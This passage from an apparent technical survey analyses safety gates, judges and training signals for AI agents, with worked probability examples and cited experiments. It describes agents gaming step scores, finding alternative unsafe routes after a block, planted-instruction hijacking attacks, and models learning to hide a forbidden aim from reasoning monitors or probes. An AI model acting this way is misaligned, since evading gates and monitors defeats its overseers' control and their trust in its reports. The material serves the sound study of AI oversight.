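A = A_out + λ · A_proc,

where A_out measures how the finished edit compared with other attempts at the same task, A_proc compares the step with the same-numbered step in those attempts, and λ sets the weight of the step score. They tried λ = 0 throughout, λ = 0.5 throughout, and λ = 0.5 at first, falling to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates.

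| Training signal | Score over all tasks | Score on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Outcome and steps, fixed weight | Not as good as outcome only on three of four task types | 0.239 |
| Outcome and steps, fading weight | 0.447 | 0.293 |

At first, training on the step scores improved the agent's tool use and got it to look at the footage. With the fixed weight, it later began to reason at excessive length and make redundant tool calls. Its step scores kept rising while it finished fewer tasks and its edits got worse. Fading out the step scores kept the early benefit. The longest tasks averaged more than 60 turns, and the gain on shorter ones was small. The experiment covered one model and one kind of work, with only 26 test tasks of the longest type, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

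### Penalising bad steps

The editing judge had the difficult task of deciding whether a step was good, but certain bad steps can be much easier to recognise. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider agents that make phone calls for people. Calling outside business hours doesn't stop the agent from resolving a billing dispute, and may help, so an outcome reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. A simple rule can detect such a call and penalise that step.

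The penalty also lets the agent learn when every attempt fails. Many current training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If four attempts all fail, each scores 0, so none is above or below average and the agent learns nothing. If one of the four also ran a destructive command and lost a point, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −1. The average is −0.25, so training mildly reinforces the three harmless attempts and strongly discourages the destructive one.

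On a benchmark of shell tasks, a small model trained only on outcomes committed 3.71 violations per task, while one also trained with penalties committed 0.66. The second model took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not simply become passive. Both models rarely solved a task (12.2% and 9.7%, a difference within the noise), so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the penalties would reduce a capable agent's success rate.

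When Li and Shi used the penalty without an outcome reward, the agent stopped solving tasks in every run, in effect learning to take the null action. They therefore advise keeping the outcome reward as the main signal, penalising specific actions but never a lack of progress, and giving some credit for the compliant alternative, such as checking a precondition before making a call.

The evidence suggests training mainly on outcomes wherever somebody can score them, and using exact rules to penalise bad steps throughout. A model's scores for individual steps seem most useful early in training, or for ranking attempts that all failed, which is how *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses them. MONA cannot follow this advice in full, because it relies on forecasts of each step's value to keep later outcomes out of the training signal.

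### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

A gate can apply a spending cap exactly, but a rule such as "send no personal data" needs a judge that will sometimes be wrong. The judge typically scores how suspicious each proposed action looks, and the gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more acceptable actions.

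Suppose the judge's only evidence is whether a command mentions the production system, and that 60% of violations and 10% of acceptable commands mention it. Blocking those commands gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 10%. To halve the misses, the gate would have to block half of the remaining commands at random, because the judge has no evidence to distinguish them. This would lower the miss rate to 20% but raise the false-block rate to 55%.

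Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to this choice. The best gate ranks actions by how much more likely the evidence is if the action is a violation than if it is acceptable, and blocks the highest-ranked first. No combination of judges that use the same evidence can do better. Additional evidence can improve the gate if it separates the remaining cases, for instance by showing who owns the file. The two-cases test covers the extreme case, in which violations and acceptable actions produce the same evidence equally often and the gate can do no better than blocking at random.

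Guaranteeing a low miss rate can require blocking many ordinary tasks. Ray gave 23 judges 97 ordinary and 35 malicious task descriptions, and set each threshold by a method that guarantees a chosen miss rate on average, as long as later violations resemble the examples. To guarantee 5%, every judge had to block every task. To guarantee 10%, a judge built on the model Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks and missed 1% of the malicious ones.

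The first of these results is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because each threshold rested on only 17 or 18 malicious examples. Even if a judge catches all n examples, the method counts the risk of missing the next one as 1/(n + 1). With 18 examples this is 5.3%, so even a perfect judge could not have met a 5% guarantee without blocking everything. The descriptions also lacked the context that a gate would normally have.

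### How misses add up

A gate on a working agent makes many decisions, and one miss may be enough to cause harm. Let H be the number of actions the agent proposes, q the probability that any one of them is a violation, and β the probability that the gate misses a violation. A given step lets a violation through with probability qβ and does not with probability 1 − qβ. If the steps are independent, the probability that all H of them go well is (1 − qβ)^H, so the probability of at least one miss is

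1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

| Share of proposals that are violations (q) | Miss rate (β) | Steps (H) | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 20 | 64% |
| 100% | 0.26% | 20 | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 20 | 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 2,000 | 63% |

If an agent attempts a violation at each of 20 steps, a gate that stops 95% of violations will probably let at least one through. The gate's miss rate would have to be about 20 times lower to reduce that risk to 5%. An agent that rarely attempts a violation is much safer over 20 steps, but not over 2,000.

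Independence is a strong assumption. If the gate's misses all come from one blind spot, such as a script it can't read, it will catch every violation by an agent that never writes such scripts, however long the agent works, but miss even the first violation by an agent that always writes them. Ray gives a bound that doesn't need independence by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of steps, so a 5% risk over 20 steps allows a miss rate of 0.25% per step. The miss rate must still be measured on examples like the violations the gate will face. An attacker who raises it by one percentage point by disguising violations could add up to 20 points to the risk over the whole task.

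### What the agent does after a block

These calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed. To find out what happens when they aren't, Ray ran an agent built on a seven-billion-parameter model through 949 test episodes without a gate, then repeated them with each of two gates. The attacks used planted instructions to try to hijack the agent.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
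|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge reduced attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls and reduced its successes by more than a quarter. The larger judge interfered much less, and its effect on attacks could have been due to chance. StepGuard, from Zheng and colleagues, prevented most attacks with little disruption to the agent's ordinary work. It protected a stronger agent on partly different tests, but its results suggest that a trained guard need not be as disruptive as the smaller judge.

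Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. In a paired rerun of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge and 5 only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that the gates caused some attacks to succeed. If the agent's behavior varies between runs, some of these differences could also be due to chance, especially for the larger judge.

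Blocking can create attacks because the agent reads the refusal and responds to it. An agent that can't delete a folder may give up, ask the user, or write a script that does the same thing. Ray compares two imaginary agents that behave identically when nobody interferes. After a block, the first proposes only acceptable actions, while the second may propose a fresh violation. If each doubtful proposal has an even chance of being a violation and the judge can't tell which ones are, a gate that must let no violation through wrongly blocks an average of 0.5 actions with the first agent and 1 with the second. The overseer can't tell which agent it has from recordings made without a gate.

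In the experiment that Dantas and colleagues cite, the blocked agents behaved like the second one and found other unsafe routes. A developer therefore has to test a gate with the agent running behind it, because replaying old logs shows only which actions the gate would have blocked among those the agent chose without it.

Keeping a record of the gate's own decisions also helps. In a two-step model of an agent that retries, Ray calculated the lowest cost at which a gate could keep the risk under 5%. The cost was 1.137 for a gate with one fixed threshold, 0.863 for one that could change its threshold between steps, and 0.551 for one that used the full history. The model is artificial, but the ordering makes sense, because a proposal that follows a block deserves a different level of suspicion from a first attempt.

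### Training the agent to pass the check

A developer could try to avoid this blocking by training the agent on the gate's verdicts, so that it stops proposing violations. But training reinforces whatever passes the gate, including violations that the gate fails to detect.

Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in a month and a check catches 95 of them. The developer penalises every violation the check catches until it catches none. If the agent has stopped committing all 95, 5 violations remain. If it has stopped committing 75 and replaced the other 20 with versions the check misses, 25 remain. The check catches none of them in either case. Its miss rate was 5% before training and is 100% on the remaining violations, so the earlier rate no longer applies.

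This happened in a mild form to the film-editing agent, whose step scores rose while its edits got worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns that when judges reward plausible-looking steps, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Exact rules are less vulnerable because they check things with definite answers, such as whether a command went out during business hours. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are also hard to exploit, as long as the verifier is trustworthy.

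Zhao and colleagues could see the problem because they also measured the quality of the finished edit. An overseer who trains an agent against a check on deletions can likewise inspect the repository afterwards. For intent, the overseer may have only signs such as written reasoning or a probe's output, and no second measurement to compare them with. If training penalises reasoning that mentions a forbidden aim, the agent can drop the aim or stop mentioning it. Both earn the same reward, and the second may require a much smaller change to the model. This argument relies on an analogy, since the film-editing experiment did not involve a check on intent. But the analogy seems strong, and a mistake about intent would be unusually hard to discover.

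As a precaution, developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only for audits. Confession training applies a related idea by scoring the confession separately from the task. A held-out check becomes less reliable if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose a probe misses 10% of models with a hidden aim, and every model a developer trains has one. If the developer discards each version that fails and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Keeping the version that passes selects for evading the probe, even though the developer never trained on it. An audit of intent is most informative the first time, and after a failure the developer should look for the cause before trying again.

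### Methods for each kind of evidence

The table matches each kind of evidence with the gates and training signals that can use it. It lists comparisons between runs separately, because neither a complete log nor the final state of the world can replace them.

| Evidence | Suitable gate | Suitable training signal | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Fixed lists of harmless and forbidden actions; narrow credentials | Exact penalties for bad actions, alongside a reward for the outcome | The same action can be harmless or harmful; penalties alone teach inaction |
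| Trajectory | Counters, data labels, or a judge that reads the request and the log | Reward machines; step scores that fade out; goals with deadlines | Misses add up over many steps, and the agent changes course after a block |
| World state | Look up the facts before acting; hold changes back until someone has inspected them | Reward for the final state, including anything the agent should have left alone | Harm outside the measured state, or harm that appears later |
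| Several possible runs | Withhold the sensitive information, or enforce a stricter rule on single runs | Rewards for matched pairs of runs | Expensive to test, and the stricter rule blocks acceptable work |
| Intent | Limits on access, and a stop after repeated blocked attempts | Preferably none; keep probes and readings of the agent's reasoning for audits | The agent learns to hide the signs while keeping the aim |
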